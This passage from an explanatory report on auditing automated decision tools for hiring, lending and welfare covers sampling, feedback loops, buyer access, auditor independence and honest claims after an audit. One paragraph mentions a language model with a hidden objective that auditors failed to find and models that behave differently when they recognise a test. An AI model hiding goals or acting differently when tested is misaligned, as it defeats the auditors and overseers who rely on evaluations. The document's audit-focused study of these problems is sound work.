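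However, this sample no longer represents all applicants. If the team finds three failures in its 500 records and reports a rate of 0.6 per cent, it exaggerates the true rate sixtyfold. The team has to weight each record by the number of applicants it represents. Each reviewed applicant who trained abroad represents 2.5 people (1,000/400), so three failures suggest seven or eight in that group. Each of the 100 others represents 990 people. If the team finds no failures among them, there could still be almost 3,000 in the rest of their group, and finding one would add 990 to the estimate. A team that also wants to know how common a fault is therefore needs a much larger random sample.

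Auditors can target their checks only if they already suspect a fault. Suspicion can come from complaints or from cases where two models disagree. Engineers can also write thousands of artificial CVs with unusual features, but only features that somebody thinks of. A rare fault that nobody suspects is still very hard to find before it harms someone.

### When a model shapes the evidence about itself

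A lender that retrains its model on its own customers keeps learning about the kinds of people it already accepts. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained this way 500 times, with new applicants from the same artificial population each time. The lender ended up with no customers from one range of a particular feature, although applicants were especially common in that range. Tests on past customers suggested that 1.4 per cent of the people the model accepted would be bad risks, but among new applicants the figure was 21 per cent.

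The model gradually improved as it got more data, so the lender would have seen no sign of decline. But the bad rate among the people it accepted was about six percentage points higher than for a model trained on everyone's outcomes.

Investigations can create a similar loop. Suppose that 5 per cent of welfare claims contain errors in each of two districts. An agency's model assigns 300 investigations to one district and 100 to the other, and investigators find about 15 and 5 errors. If engineers retrain the model on the number of errors found in each district, it will assign even more investigations to the first. Dividing errors by investigations would show that the two rates are equal, if the investigated claims are typical of each district.

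Decisions also affect what people do next. An applicant who can't get a loan can't build the repayment record that would help her get one later. If women hear that an employer rarely interviews women, many may stop applying. If only the strongest still apply, women's selection rate could recover even though the tool hasn't improved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a proof that simple solutions don't guarantee fairness when decisions affect the population and outcomes are visible only for approved people. It proposes a method that predicts the missing outcomes and accounts for their uncertainty. The method did about as well as one that knew every outcome, but the tests were partly simulated.

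The most dependable remedy is to make a few decisions at random. A welfare agency could pick claims at random for one in ten of its investigations and use only those to estimate how common errors are. It should also record which cases the model selected, so that engineers don't later mistake them for a fair sample of all claims.

### What can a buyer test?

An employer that leases a CV tool can learn a lot from its own records, but it needs the vendor's help to answer many of the most important questions.

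| Question | What the employer needs |
|---|---|
| Do selection rates differ between groups? | Its own applications, scores and data on applicants' groups |
| Does a name or a career break change the score? | Permission to submit test CVs |
| Did the update cause a change? | The old version, to run on the same CVs |
| What does the tool predict, and whose records did it learn from? | The training data, or a reliable description of it |
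| Does the model have habits that ordinary tests don't trigger? | Often the training data or the model's internal workings |

Obermeyer and colleagues, who had unusually good access, observe that without an algorithm's training data, objective and method, outsiders "can only guess" at what causes a disparity. They may still be able to guess well. Coots and colleagues received every feature that the lending platform used, but the lender withheld its risk score. They trained their own model on the same features and found that it overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. To check whether the lender's model probably made the same errors, they compared default rates among borrowers who paid the same interest rate. As they expected, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than white borrowers. A regulator could repeat this check with only interest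 rates, repayments and estimates of borrowers' gender and race.

Language models are harder to examine this way because they have so many possible behaviours. Rao and colleagues note that when human teams searched a language model for a hidden objective, the team without access to the training data failed. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say that testing only a model's outputs is not enough for a rigorous safety assessment, and they cite research suggesting that such tests miss risks. Developers worry that deeper access could lead to theft or misuse. One proposal is to let auditors examine a model inside a secure computing environment. However, the developer may want to keep the model's design secret from the auditors, who may want to keep their tests secret from the developer, and researchers have hardly explored how to protect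 both. Even full access would not remove every doubt, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Buyers also can't audit models they don't know their staff are using. One participant in the NIST workshops raised the problem of employees using AI systems on personal devices. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a private chatbot account, the chatbot's output may influence who gets an interview without leaving any record an audit team can see.

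### When people have reasons not to find a problem

NIST workshop participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to control it. Suppose the head of recruitment has to keep women's impact ratio at 0.8 or above, and the tool shortlists 20 of every 100 men and 12 of every 100 women. Shortlisting four more of every 100 women would meet the target, even if recruiters never interviewed them. The employer can make this harder by also counting interviews and job offers, and by having someone outside recruitment choose the measures. The participants also worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. An employer might measure selection rates by sex every month because it has the data, and never look at disability.

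Findings without an owner are also easy to ignore, so the employer should keep a list that gives each one a responsible person and a deadline.

Outside auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. Ziosi and colleagues cite research that found many supposedly external early AI audits weren't fully independent. The developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what the audit would cover, and in some cases could stop the auditor from publishing bad results. These arrangements may favour quick numerical tests over slower studies of how a system affects people. Even an honest auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to choose, between two equally defensible measures, the one that makes the client look better.

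Ziosi and colleagues list several proposed remedies. Regulators could keep a list of approved auditors and rotate them, companies could pay into a shared fund, and auditors could have a legal right to publish critical findings. It isn't clear who would enforce these rules. Rotation may do little for audits of the most advanced models, because only a few organisations have the skills and computing power to do them well. In the meantime, an employer can agree in the contract to pay the auditor regardless of the result and to let the auditor publish it. This removes some of the pressure on the auditor, although the employer still chooses whom to hire next time.

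### What can an organisation say after a clean audit?

If the corrected CV tool passes every test, the employer could reasonably publish a statement like this: "From March to August, version 4.2 shortlisted women and men at rates that differed by less than five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Our reviewers found no misread CVs in 500 random records, so the rate of errors they would recognise is probably below 0.6 per cent." The statement should also say which groups were too small to assess, which questions the vendor would not help answer, and that nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

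The audit is good evidence that the version tested had no large problems of the kinds the auditors tested for, among the people who applied. The employer cannot conclude from it that the tool is fair or that it has harmed nobody. If the vendor installs an update in September, the employer can no longer assume that the results apply, and it should say so until it has tested the new version.
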